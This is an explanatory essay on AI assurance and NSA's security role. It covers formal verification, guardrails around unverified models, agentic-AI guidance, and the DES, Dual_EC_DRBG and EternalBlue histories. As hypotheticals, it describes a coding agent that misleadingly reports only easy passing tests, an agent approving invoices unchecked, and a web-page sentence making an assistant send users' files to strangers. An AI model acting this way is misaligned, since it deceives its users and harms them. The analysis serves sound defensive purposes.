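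Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck in verification has moved from writing proofs to deciding what to prove, which includes the specifications, models and assumptions. Their employer sells verification, so they have an interest in this being difficult, but the projects above support their claim. AI can help to write specifications too, though a proof checker can't tell whether a formal statement means what somebody intended. In *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) prove that no algorithm can always resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose, which is usually less vague than a request for software. They also give examples in which an AI system translated mathematics into a formal statement with a different meaning and the checker accepted the result.

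### Why "does not deceive" is different

Someone who wants to verify an AI model therefore has to start with a specification. Everyone can agree on one for "does not write past the buffer", but there is nothing definite to prove for "does not deceive" because it has no such specification. This is the main argument that proof can't establish whether a model behaves as intended, which is the third question of AI assurance.

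Honesty is hard to specify formally. Requiring every answer to be true would count innocent mistakes as lies. "The model never says what it believes is false" is closer, but it requires an exact definition of what a model believes in terms of the billions of numbers inside it. It also allows some deception. For example, a programming agent could run only the easy tests and report, "All the tests I ran passed." The report would be true, and the agent would believe it, but it would mislead the user.

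The argument is convincing for now, though it doesn't show that nobody will ever find a good definition, and it applies only to the whole property. A narrower property, such as "the agent's report lists every test in the log", is precise enough to prove for a particular reporting program, and it would catch this trick.

#### Guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want to specify what must not happen in the world, which would avoid the need to define deception. In 2024, a group including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell set out a well-known version, "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI system's actions will, or very probably will, lead to acceptable outcomes.

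The water utility with an AI system for its chlorine could do this. Suppose its tank holds a million litres and the chlorine must stay at or below 4 milligrams per litre. The world model is one equation:

new concentration = old concentration + (dose ÷ volume of water)

If the tank is at 3 milligrams of chlorine per litre and the AI system tries to add another 2 kilograms, the concentration would rise to 5 milligrams per litre, so the verifier blocks the request. It does so whether the AI system made a mistake or was trying to poison the town. The guarantee depends on the sensor being accurate and the chlorine mixing evenly, both of which engineers can check.

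The objection is that most of the harms people fear from AI depend on what people do and believe, which is harder to model than a tank of chlorine. To prove that a piece of chemical advice is harmless, the world model would have to include the person who receives it and everything that person might do with it. To prove that a statement won't mislead, the model would have to predict what a reader will come to believe. Supporters can reply that a world model can give cautious ranges instead of exact predictions. This works well for chlorine, but in human affairs a range wide enough to be reliable would probably include a disaster for almost any action, so the verifier would reject nearly everything.

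AI systems could also write the world model, but someone would still have to check that model against the real world, which a proof can't do. Proofs being easier to produce in 2026 therefore helps a good deal with the verifier but much less with the other two parts.

#### Small facts about networks

Researchers can also prove things about a neural network itself, because a network is a mathematical function. For example, a tiny network might compute y = 2a − 3b from two measurements of an image and report a stop sign whenever y is above zero. For a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, y is 0.4. If noise in the camera can change each measurement by up to 0.05, the lowest possible value of y is 2 × 0.45 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.15. The network therefore reports a stop sign for all the infinitely many noisy versions of that image.

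Researchers at Stanford proved similar properties in 2017 for networks of 300 neurons in an experimental system for preventing aircraft collisions. Large language models have billions of weights, and simple calculations of this kind give wider, less useful ranges with every layer.

Better methods and faster computers may reduce that problem, but these properties would still concern small numerical changes to a known input. A proof that a model refuses to help poisoners would have to cover every way of asking for help, in any language and under any pretext, and nobody knows how to express that as a range of numbers. Proofs about small numerical changes could still be valuable for a network that reads one sensor.

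#### Proof of the software around a model

The most practical response is to leave the model unverified and prove properties of the ordinary software around it. An AI agent could run in a compartment like the one that held the helicopter's camera software, and engineers could prove that the agent can't read other users' files or connect to the internet except through an approved channel. The same methods could protect a model's weights from theft, which helps with the first question of AI assurance, whether somebody can attack the system.

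The xv6 proof covers what happens when a user runs an unverified program in a restricted compartment. The program can't corrupt the kernel, but it can print anything on the screen. If the program is an AI model and a person acts on what it prints, a false statement can do harm without any breach of the compartment.

People also use agents to take actions. An AI office assistant with permission to send e-mail is an authorised user, and the HACMS team assumed that every command from an authorised user was legitimate. A proof in the style of HACMS therefore assumes an answer to the third question, which is whether this particular user deserves its authority.

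AI models also pose a technical difficulty because they usually run on graphics chips that read and write memory directly, and seL4's proofs have to assume that such devices behave properly. The drivers for these chips are far larger than seL4. AI-written proofs may eventually cover the drivers, which seem a more promising target than a model's honesty because engineers can state exactly which parts of memory a driver may touch.

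### Where to put the trust

If nobody can verify the model, a designer has to decide how much the system's safety should depend on it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, a report for a DARPA programme on AI, think it should depend on the model as little as possible. One approach, which they call "trustworthiness", tries to make the AI component itself reliable through training, built-in safeguards and testing. They prefer "dependability", which expects the component to fail and surrounds it with simpler parts that can detect and contain the failure.

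Their reason is that testing can't provide the confidence that dangerous systems need, which is typically less than one failure in a billion demands. If a system fails exactly that often, its chance of getting through *n* tests without a failure is (1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent only when *n* reaches about three billion. At one test a second, that would take 95 years. Engineers of conventional systems get the remaining confidence from understanding in detail how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for present AI, whose developers arrive at its behaviour by experiment, and they call proposals for guaranteed-safe AI "speculative". They last revised the report in June 2025, before AI made long proofs much easier to produce, but easier proofs don't explain how an AI system works.

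The chlorine verifier is a good example of such a guard. It needs only one sensor and one equation, and engineers could test it or prove it correct by ordinary methods. The designers of the Little Bird did something similar when they left an unverified operating system on the flight computer and relied on the mission computer to protect it. AI-written proofs also fit this pattern. A much simpler program checks the 1.6 million lines that an agent wrote about xv6, so nobody has to trust the agent.

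A guard is harder to build when it has to recognise objects around it. Stopping a self-driving car from hitting a cyclist requires recognising the cyclist, which itself takes AI. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several different systems that are unlikely to make the same mistake, limiting the conditions in which each one works, and adding further guards until the last ones are simple enough to engineer conventionally. They admit that designers may have to place some trust in AI components, and they describe a spectrum between their two approaches. How much safety several guards add depends on whether they fail independently, and two systems trained on similar pictures may miss the same cyclist.

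The lack of a specification for a general-purpose assistant is a problem here too, because a guard needs a definition of an error. A guard can block an e-mail to a forbidden address, but there is no simple rule for recognising a misleading sentence. For such systems, Bloomfield and Rushby therefore rely more on resilience, which means detecting failures, recovering from them and learning from experience. This is reasonable for an office assistant whose mistakes somebody can correct. They say resilience is not directly applicable where a failure would be irreversible, although the same methods could detect near misses early enough for people to impose controls.

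## NSA's security guidance and its two missions

Some of NSA's security advice rests on secrets, so people who follow it have to trust the agency because they can't check the advice as they could check a proof by computer. NSA intercepts foreign hackers' communications and breaks into computers itself, so it knows about attacks that other advisers have never seen. But outsiders also have a reason to doubt NSA, because it can use flaws to break into computers that it would otherwise help to fix.

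### From orders to free advice

NSA's most forceful documents, such as its director's emergency directives, set requirements for national security systems. NSA also approves the encryption algorithms that protect these systems. Some are secret, but for commercial products NSA mostly chooses from NIST's public standards, and it is sometimes stricter than NIST. AES, NIST's main encryption standard, allows keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits, but NSA's 2022 list allows only 256-bit keys. A company that wants to sell to the military therefore has a reason to support 256-bit keys, and its civilian customers can use them too.

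NSA runs a programme in which private laboratories test firewalls, phones and other commercial products against published requirements. Operators of national security systems are generally supposed to buy from the resulting list. Another NSA programme lets agencies protect secrets with two independent layers of commercial encryption, so that a flaw in one layer doesn't expose the data.

NSA's information sheets are free, public and voluntary. A hospital can follow one without otherwise dealing with the agency. The sheets are the only part of NSA's work that most civilian organisations will ever use.

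### What spying adds

NSA can sometimes see the attacker's side, whereas security companies mostly see attacks on their own customers and CISA mostly sees attacks on civilian agencies and critical infrastructure. In August 2020, NSA and the FBI published an advisory on Drovorub, Linux malware that nobody had publicly described. They attributed it to a specific unit of Russian military intelligence and explained how to detect it.

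An operator didn't have to trust NSA to run the detection rules and see whether they found anything. NSA did not publish all its evidence of who wrote the software, so the operator couldn't check that claim, but removing the software doesn't require knowing who wrote it.

### Guidance on AI

NSA set up an AI Security Center in 2023 to promote the secure use of AI in national security systems and defence companies, according to the news site MeriTalk. The center's first guidance, in April 2024, was for organisations in both areas that run AI systems built by others. In the announcement, reproduced by CSIAC, NSA's cybersecurity director said the agency could offer "advanced threat analysis" as well as AI expertise.

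NSA's later guidance covers more of the work of building and using AI. Its *News & Highlights* page lists a May 2025 sheet on protecting the data that AI systems learn from and use, and a December 2025 sheet on AI in operational technology, the computers that control pumps, power stations and other physical equipment. CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* describes NSA's March 2026 guidance on the AI supply chain, which includes training data, models, software, hardware and outside services.

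"Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services" followed on 30 April 2026. NSA and CISA published it with agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, their partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. It runs to 30 pages and is the alliance's first cybersecurity guidance specifically on AI agents, according to Mayer Brown's *Multi-Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary. NSA (2026) lists five kinds of risk in its announcement. For a company that uses an agent to pay its invoices, they might look like this:

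- *Privilege.* The agent can make payments of any size, so a single deceptive e-mail could empty the account.
- *Design and configuration.* Whoever installed the agent gave it the finance director's password instead of an account of its own.
- *Behaviour.* A manager tells the agent to clear the backlog by Friday, and it approves every invoice without checking any of them.
- *Structure.* The agent accepts messages from a supplier's agent, so a hacker who controls the supplier's agent can reach the company's money.
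- *Accountability.* After a bad payment, nobody can work out which agent approved it or why.

The guidance recommends introducing agents gradually, monitoring them closely and keeping people in charge. For example, a company could let its agent draft payments for a month, then let it pay bills under $200 while a person approves the rest. In a passage that TinyFish quotes, the guidance advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly until security practices and evaluation methods mature. It prioritises being able to contain and reverse mistakes over efficiency.

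This is much like surrounding an unreliable component with simple guards. The behaviour category also includes misaligned goals and deception, so the guidance extends to the third question of AI assurance, whether a model behaves as intended. It mostly helps an organisation limit the damage from an agent that misbehaves, which is easier than predicting whether the agent will misbehave.

None of this advice depends on intercepted messages. A finance director can see why a $200 limit is a good idea without trusting NSA, so the agency's intelligence mission is hardly a reason to ignore the advice. NSA's main contribution may be its reputation, which can make ordinary engineering advice harder for a busy manager to put off. Trust matters much more when the reason for the advice is secret.

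### Two missions, one set of computers

NSA's two missions are to break into foreign systems and to protect American ones. These rarely conflicted when each country's armed forces had their own cipher machines. Now a foreign ministry and a hospital in Ohio may run the same version of Windows, and a flaw that could help NSA break into the ministry also puts the hospital at risk.

In December 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama recommended moving NSA's defensive directorate into a separate agency. The administration didn't do so, and in 2016 NSA instead merged its intelligence and defensive directorates. In 2019 it set up a new directorate for cybersecurity. The case for keeping the missions together is that people who attack systems know best how to defend them. NSA's record provides mixed evidence on whether the public benefits from this.

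### DES: strong tables and a short key

In the early 1970s the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, wanted a single encryption algorithm for the government's unclassified data. NIST's short history, *Data Encryption Standard*, describes how the Bureau asked NSA to help judge the candidates. The first call for algorithms, in 1973, produced nothing suitable. IBM answered the second, in August 1974, and its cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

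DES encrypts a message 64 bits at a time, in sixteen rounds, using a secret 56-bit key. Each round uses eight tables, called S-boxes, and each table replaces six bits with four. IBM would not fully explain how it had chosen the numbers in the tables, saying that NSA had asked it not to discuss some of what the agency had learned in testing the cipher. Some critics suspected that the tables contained a trapdoor, a secret shortcut that would let NSA read messages without the key.

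#### The tables

A better explanation came in the 1990s. Biham and Shamir published an attack in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* that follows the difference between two messages through the cipher. The attacker chooses both messages and gets the target to encrypt them. Suppose that 1010 and 1000 are parts of the two messages and the matching part of the key is 0110. DES flips each message's bits where the key has a 1, which gives 1100 and 1110. These still differ only in the third bit, so the attacker knows the difference going into the table without knowing the key.

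If the table nearly always turned that difference into the same output difference, the attacker could predict what would happen in the next round, and eventually deduce parts of the key. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, revealed that the IBM team he worked on had known about this attack by 1974 and had designed the tables to resist it. Each input difference can come from 32 pairs of inputs, and the team allowed at most eight of those pairs to produce the same output difference. An attacker can therefore predict a table's output difference at most a quarter of the time. Ten such predictions in a row would all succeed about once in a million attempts.

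As a result, the best version of the attack at the time needed about 160 trillion chosen messages, which made it impractical. After discussions with NSA, IBM kept its design rules secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked on many other ciphers.

Accounts differ on how much NSA contributed to IBM's tables. People often say that it changed them and made them stronger. An assessment by Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, printed in the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), credits NSA with suggesting improvements to them. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) says that NSA only "indirectly assisted" with the tables and did not tamper with the design. Coppersmith mentions technical advice from NSA but describes the defence against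 the attack as his team's work. Regardless of who chose the tables' values, NSA knew about the attack and accepted a public standard that resisted it.

#### The key

NSA's role in shortening the key reflects less well on the agency. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient. The original proposal was for 64 bits, and NSA at one stage wanted 48. Each bit removed from a key halves the number of keys an attacker has to try.

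At a Bureau workshop in 1976, most participants thought that a machine costing $10 million to $12 million could try every DES key, taking between six months and ten years. The Senate committee reported that most scientists it consulted expected DES to be adequate for at least five to ten years. In 1998 EFF, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tried 88 billion keys a second and found a DES key in 56 hours.

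The machine was rather lucky to finish so soon. At that speed, trying every key would take these times:

| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 2⁴⁸, about 280 trillion | 53 minutes |
| 56 bits | 2⁵⁶, about 72 quadrillion | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits | 2⁶⁴, about 18 quintillion | 6.6 years |

Felten knew of no technical reason for cutting the key to 56 bits, and pointed out that a 64-bit version would have been just as fast. He thinks the cut may be an early sign of mixed motives. This is an inference, and the Senate committee reported that IBM had agreed the key was more than adequate for commercial use. But an agency with more computing power than anyone else would want strong tables and a short key, because the tables ruled out clever attacks and left mainly trying every key, which takes a lot of computing power.

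DES therefore supports both sides of the argument about NSA. The agency helped keep a public cipher free of a weakness that almost nobody else knew about. But for about fifteen years, outsiders couldn't tell whether its advice about the tables had strengthened the cipher or put a trapdoor in it.

### Dual_EC_DRBG: a standard with a secret key

Encryption needs random numbers that an attacker can't predict. Computers usually collect a little real randomness and stretch it into a long series with an algorithm called a pseudorandom number generator. Anyone who can predict the series can work out the secret keys that come from it. In June 2006 NIST published a standard with four such generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which came from NSA.

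#### How the back door works

Dual_EC uses points on an elliptic curve. A mathematical rule defines how to add two of these points to get a third, and multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it to itself repeatedly. A computer can easily calculate *sP* from a point *P* and a large number *s*, but nobody knows a practical way to find *s* from *P* and *sP*.

The standard fixes two points, *P* and *Q*, for everyone. The generator keeps a secret number *s*, called its state, and repeats two steps:

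1. It calculates *sQ*, takes the horizontal coordinate, drops the first 16 bits and outputs the rest.
2. It calculates *sP* and uses the horizontal coordinate as the new *s*.

Some number *d* satisfies *P* = *dQ*. Ordinary users can't find it, but whoever chose the points could have picked *d* first and calculated the points from it. That person can take one output and try all 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possibilities for the missing bits, one of which gives the point *sQ*. Multiplying that point by *d* gives

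*d* × *sQ* = *s* × *dQ* = *sP*

and the horizontal coordinate of *sP* is the generator's next state. From there, the attacker can calculate every later output, as long as the user adds no fresh randomness.

Ordinary numbers show the trick. Let *Q* be 7 and *d* be 3, so that *P* is 21, and let the secret *s* be 5. The generator outputs 5 × 7 = 35, and its next state is 5 × 21 = 105. The attacker multiplies 35 by 3 and also gets 105, without ever learning that *s* was 5. (With ordinary numbers anybody could divide 35 by 7, which is why the generator needs a curve.)

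The attacker still has to tell which of the 65,536 guesses was right. About half can be ruled out at once because they don't correspond to points on the curve. *The basic back door*, a technical explanation of the attack, describes testing the rest by comparing each candidate's prediction with the next block of output. In *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, Shumow and Ferguson tried this with points of their own, and 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the right guess every time.

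#### Warnings before and after publication

In October 2004, John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer working on the standard, asked where *Q* had come from. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reprints the reply from Don Johnson, who was working on a related industry standard. Johnson explained that *Q* was in essence a public key for some random private key. *Q* could have been generated in a way that made *d* very hard for anyone to know, but NSA had rejected this idea and Johnson was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

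When others on the industry committee raised the possibility of a back door, NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that it wanted existing devices that used them to pass federal certification. NIST added instructions for users to generate their own points but advised against doing so. Products with their own points could not be certified, so companies that needed a certificate to sell to the government could not make this safer choice.

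In August 2007 Shumow and Ferguson, who worked for Microsoft, described the attack at a cryptography conference. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door and did not know whether the designer had the secret number. One remedy they suggested was for the generator to drop half of each output instead of 16 bits. An attacker would then have to try about 2¹²⁸ possibilities, which is infeasible.

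Schneier's *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* brought the warning to a wider audience that November. NIST kept the algorithm, replying that it had no evidence anyone had the secret number. The lack of evidence was a poor test, because anyone who had the number would have had good reason to hide it.

In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA programme to insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption and influence standards. The *New York Times* linked the programme to Dual_EC. In December, Reuters reported that NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in one of its software libraries.

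Within days of the first reports, NIST advised people to stop using the algorithm. According to *Dual EC DRBG*, a site that collects research on the subject, NIST proposed removing the algorithm in April 2014 and published the revised standard in June 2015, almost eight years after the public warning.

#### How strong the case is

Nobody has publicly shown that NSA has *d*, but Felten thought it highly likely that the agency had created a trapdoor. Bernstein and colleagues helped show that such a trapdoor would work in practice. Their group replaced the points in several software libraries with points for which they knew *d*, then attacked encrypted web connections. The attack took about two and a half seconds with 16 processors against one version of RSA's library, and up to three hours against Microsoft's in the hardest case they timed for it.

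Richard George, a former technical director of NSA's defensive directorate, gave an innocent explanation in 2014. He said NSA wanted to use the algorithm itself and expected nobody else to choose anything so slow and ugly. This may be true of some people involved, but it is hard to reconcile with the payment to RSA, which made the algorithm the default for customers who would never have chosen it.

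A back door of this kind can also help other attackers. In December 2015 Juniper, which makes network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in some of its firewalls. Researchers found that Juniper had used Dual_EC with its own *Q*, and that an intruder had replaced that *Q* with another. The design allowed whoever chose *Q* to have a secret number, so the intruder didn't need NSA's.

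#### The outside review

After the disclosures, NIST's director asked the agency's outside advisers to review how it wrote cryptographic standards. The advisers recruited seven experts, including Felten. NIST staff told the experts that they had considered whether they thought an algorithm had a trapdoor, when they should have considered whether to include an algorithm that could have one.

Part of the problem was NIST's lack of expertise. In notes on an early draft, Kelsey wrote that he had reached "the limit of my competence" on the mathematics behind Dual_EC, and he asked NSA and others for help. Felten concluded that NIST had twice deferred to NSA when it had good reason to remove the algorithm, once over a possible back door and once over a bias in the output. Dropping more of each output to fix the bias would also have closed the back door.

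The NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and be able to assess and reject NSA's advice. It also recommended that NIST request changes to its duty to consult NSA, which dates from the 1987 Act, wherever that duty hindered good standards. NIST said it would require standards to acknowledge all of NSA's contributions.

The experts also looked at the memorandum between NIST and NSA. The 2010 version, which replaced the one from 1989, dropped the clause that stopped NIST from acting during a dispute. A joint working group still had to review new techniques before NIST made them public.

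### EternalBlue and the decision to disclose

An agency can benefit from a flaw it had no part in creating. EternalBlue was an NSA hacking tool that broke into Windows computers through a flaw in their file-sharing software, related to the buffer mistake described earlier. According to former officials who spoke to the *Washington Post*, NSA used the tool for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw.

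Someone stole EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, WannaCry, which the US government blames on North Korea, used the tool to spread around the world and disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts in England. In June, NotPetya, which the US government blames on Russia's military, used it too. The White House estimated NotPetya's damage at $10 billion.

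Organisations that hadn't installed the patch after two months deserve some of the blame, but five more years would have given far more of them time to install it or replace their old computers. However, officials said the tool had produced a great deal of intelligence, and outsiders can't judge how valuable that intelligence was.

#### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government makes such decisions through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter it published in November 2017. An agency that learns of a new flaw that isn't publicly known reports it to a secretariat, which NSA runs. Other agencies then have five business days to say whether they have an interest in the flaw. A board with members from ten departments and agencies, including Commerce and Homeland Security, considers how many people use the product, how much harm the flaw could do, whether others are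 likely to find it, and how useful it is for intelligence. The board votes if the agencies can't agree. If it decides to keep a flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year.

Whether an agency should keep a flaw secret depends largely on the chance that somebody else will find it. A 10 per cent chance each year becomes 41 per cent over five years (1 − 0.9⁵), and a 30 per cent chance becomes 83 per cent. The AI Cyber Challenge showed that software can find flaws with no human help, so the higher figure is becoming more realistic. An agency that keeps a flaw today should expect a shorter period of exclusive use than NSA had with EternalBlue. These figures exclude the risk of theft, which is how EternalBlue got out.

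The government does disclose serious flaws. In January 2020 NSA publicly took credit for reporting a Windows flaw that could make malicious software look as though it came from a trusted company. The government said it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten that had gone through the process in earlier years. But it didn't say how many it kept secret, so nobody outside can work out what share it discloses.

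The procedure is better than letting the people who use the flaw decide, because departments with other interests have a vote. Its main weakness is that the public cannot check the results.

### Should such an agency set public standards?

The argument against relying on NSA has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agency that profits from weaknesses has a reason to leave them in place.
2. Outsiders can't check advice that rests on secrets.
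3. Therefore, such an agency should not set public standards alone.

The first premise shows only that NSA has a motive to give bad advice. It doesn't imply that the agency's advice is usually bad, and the conclusion doesn't depend on that, because users of a standard can't tell which piece of secret advice is bad, and a single bad piece can expose them all.

The word "alone" makes the conclusion much easier to defend than a ban on any NSA involvement. If NIST has the expertise and authority to refuse NSA's advice, the public can get most of the benefit of NSA's knowledge with less of the risk.

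#### The reply from DES

DES is good evidence that NSA does not always weaken the standards it works on. The agency could have let the National Bureau of Standards adopt a cipher vulnerable to differential cryptanalysis, and probably nobody outside IBM would have noticed for years.

But DES does little to weaken the second premise. NSA and IBM had a respectable reason for secrecy about the DES tables, and NSA also had a secret explanation for the points in Dual_EC. Outsiders could tell the two explanations apart only after Coppersmith published the reasons for the DES tables and Snowden leaked documents about Dual_EC.

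Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by making their choices checkable. NSA could have produced *Q* by feeding a published phrase into a public scrambling function, so that anyone could repeat the calculation. This would have revealed nothing about NSA's methods, so the usual reason for secrecy didn't apply.

#### NSA's own need for secure systems

NSA's defenders also point out that American soldiers and diplomats use commercial products, so an agency responsible for protecting them would be foolish to leave those products full of flaws. This reply is strong for ordinary flaws, because a foreign service can find a mistake in Windows just as NSA can, and keeping quiet about it puts Americans at risk.

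The reply is weaker for a back door that depends on a secret number. If only NSA knows *d*, then NSA can exploit American users of Dual_EC but, at first sight, nobody else can. NSA could therefore recommend the algorithm for systems it wanted to protect and still exploit it abroad. Americans would be in danger if someone stole the number, and EternalBlue shows that NSA can't count on keeping its secrets. They would also be in danger if an intruder changed the points, as happened at Juniper.

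#### The British arrangement

Britain gives its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, a much more public role than NSA has. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre, which opened in 2016, advises companies and the public, helps victims of serious attacks and backs the Cyber Essentials scheme. In 2018 GCHQ published its own procedure for deciding whether to disclose security flaws. The procedure favours disclosure by default, and the head of the Centre has a leading role in difficult cases.

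In May 2019 Microsoft credited Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, with reporting BlueKeep, a Windows flaw that could have let malware spread from computer to computer as WannaCry did. GCHQ's spies would presumably have found the flaw very useful. The case shows that defenders inside an intelligence agency can win an argument for disclosing a flaw, though outsiders don't know how often they lose.

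The arrangement is also common among America's allies. The Australian, Canadian, New Zealand and British participants in "Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services" all belong to their countries' signals intelligence agencies. CISA was the only one of the six participants outside signals intelligence.

Britain's experience is therefore good evidence against the broader claim that a spy agency can't run a trusted public advice service. It is weaker evidence about standards, because the Centre relies heavily on public cryptographic standards, including NIST's, and seldom has to set one alone. GCHQ has had trouble when it promoted its own designs. In 2016 Steven Murdoch, a security researcher at University College London, criticised a GCHQ-backed method of encrypting phone calls because the service's operator would hold a master key to every call. GCHQ could answer that some employers need access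 to their staff's calls. The design was public, so the two sides could at least argue about this openly.

### What a withheld flaw would look like in AI

Suppose NSA discovers a sentence that, when a popular AI office assistant reads it on a web page, makes the assistant send its user's files to a stranger. The sentence would help NSA spy on a foreign ministry that used the assistant, but it would also put American hospitals that used the same assistant at serious risk. This is the closest AI equivalent to EternalBlue. A phrase that triggers a hidden backdoor in a model's weights would be similar, even if a foreign service had planted the backdoor and NSA had only found it.

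NSA could also withhold a kind of flaw that has no close equivalent in ordinary software. It might find a combination of prompts and tools that lets a model break into well-defended networks, even though the developer's own tests had found nothing. If NSA kept the combination for its own use, the developer would go on selling a dangerous model, believing it was harmless. The developer would then be wrong about the second question of AI assurance, whether the model can do dangerous things.

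The dual mission matters less for the third question, because an intelligence agency gains little from an assistant that cheats on its work unless the agency can predict or cause the cheating.

Whether NSA should disclose such flaws depends partly on how people can repair them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block the dangerous sentence for every customer on the same day, whereas in 2017 each hospital had to install the Windows patch itself. NIST's proof about guardrails also suggests that attackers could find another sentence that works, so NSA would lose less by disclosing one, though users would gain less too. On balance, this favours telling the company, since a quick repair protects the hospitals and NSA can look for another way in.

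Flaws are harder to fix in models with downloadable weights, because the developer can publish a corrected version but can't recall the copies people already have. A public announcement would tell attackers about a flaw that many of those copies still had. NSA could first warn the developer and the largest users privately, as security researchers often do with ordinary software.

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process might not cover prompts, trigger phrases or methods for drawing out dangerous abilities. Its charter excludes the misuse of a product's existing features, and an official could argue that a cleverly worded prompt is such misuse. The government could settle the matter by stating that the process covers all three. The Commerce Department already has a seat on the board and could ask CAISI, which is part of the department, to explain how a flaw would affect the model's other users.

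Outsiders can't check the classified threshold that NSA's director applies to AI models under Executive Order 14409, just as they couldn't check where *Q* came from. This secrecy is a problem even when NSA has no flaw to hide. Some of it may be justified, because a published test could show attackers which skills to look for. Technical staff from another agency, with the necessary clearances, could still repeat the test and report whether they got the same result.

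## How results passed between the agencies, and how long it took

Dividing the work among agencies is only useful if each can use what the others produce. In a hand-off, one agency builds on another's result without redoing the work behind it, though it may check the result. For example, NSA's list of approved encryption for classified systems includes a cipher that NIST chose. NSA reviewed the cipher but didn't design an alternative.

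Coordination, such as holding joint meetings, signing a memorandum or putting several logos on one document, is a weaker link than one agency relying on another's results. The working group that NIST and NSA set up in 1989 could delay a standard as easily as pass one on. One way to tell coordination from reliance is to imagine that NIST closed. NSA would have to find its own ciphers for commercial products, whereas a joint working group would just have fewer people at its meetings.

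### The Advanced Encryption Standard

By the early 1990s NIST was considering replacing DES, with its 56-bit key. According to NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard announcement*, serious planning began in 1996, and NIST asked for comments on draft requirements in January 1997. A public workshop a few months later helped settle the key lengths at 128, 192 and 256 bits, and nearly everyone there wanted the cipher to be royalty-free. In September 1997 NIST invited designs from anyone in the world.

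Researchers from 12 countries submitted ciphers, and in August 1998 NIST picked fifteen candidates for other cryptographers to attack. At the conference where the designers presented their entries, audience members quickly found an attack on Deutsche Telekom's cipher, Magenta. NIST cut the field to five in August 1999 and asked cryptographers to attack those more intensively. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and on 26 November 2001 it published the cipher as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

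NSA's known contribution was modest. It simulated how the finalists would perform in hardware and gave NIST a report, which was published in May 2000.

The standard covered only unclassified information. NSA then did its own review, and in June 2003 CNSS, the committee that sets policy for national security systems, allowed AES for classified information in its *National Policy on the Use of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2003). Any AES key length was acceptable for information up to SECRET, but TOP SECRET required 192 or 256 bits. Agencies didn't have to use AES, and NSA still had to certify each product that did, because a badly built product can leak information even if its cipher is good.

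#### Why an open contest helped with trust

Unlike the designers of DES, the AES entrants had to explain their designs publicly, and anyone can recalculate the substitution table in Rijndael, the winning cipher, from a published formula. Many of the people best able to find a flaw were rival entrants, who had a strong incentive to look for one. A bank that distrusted the American government could take comfort in knowing that two Belgians had designed the cipher and that the losing teams had failed to break it.

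NSA's approval of AES for TOP SECRET information added a kind of evidence for the cipher's security that DES never had. NSA might know of attacks that the losing teams had missed, but approving AES would then have put American secrets at risk. The evidence isn't conclusive, since NSA might have accepted a back door like Dual_EC_DRBG's if it thought no one else could use it, but AES has no unexplained constants that could hide one.

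People had reason to trust the AES contest more than NIST, the agency that ran it. Less than five years after AES, NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG, which had not been through any contest. When NIST needed another set of ciphers after the Dual_EC_DRBG scandal, it held a contest again, as it had in 1997.

### Post-quantum cryptography

Most secure internet connections begin with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never communicated before agree on a secret key and check each other's digital signatures. A large enough quantum computer could break the methods in common use. NSA says it doesn't know when one will exist. A spy can record encrypted messages today and read them once such a computer is built, so governments have to change their encryption well before then.

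NIST issued its call for replacements in December 2016 and accepted 69 entries a year later. Two prominent entries failed more than four years after that. In February 2022, Ward Beullens, a cryptographer at IBM, showed that he could recover a key for the smallest version of Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, in a weekend on a laptop. That July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke the smallest version of SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST had advanced SIKE to another round less than four weeks earlier.

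If NIST had kept to the AES timetable, it would have finished in early 2021, when both schemes appeared sound. It might then have made Rainbow a standard. The extra years were useful because people spent them attacking the candidates.

In August 2024, NIST published three post-quantum standards: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) explains that NSA chose from NIST's selections after its own analysis. NSA requires the strongest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA at every level of classification and doesn't allow SLH-DSA. It has no plans to add later NIST post-quantum standards, because every extra algorithm makes it harder for systems to work together.

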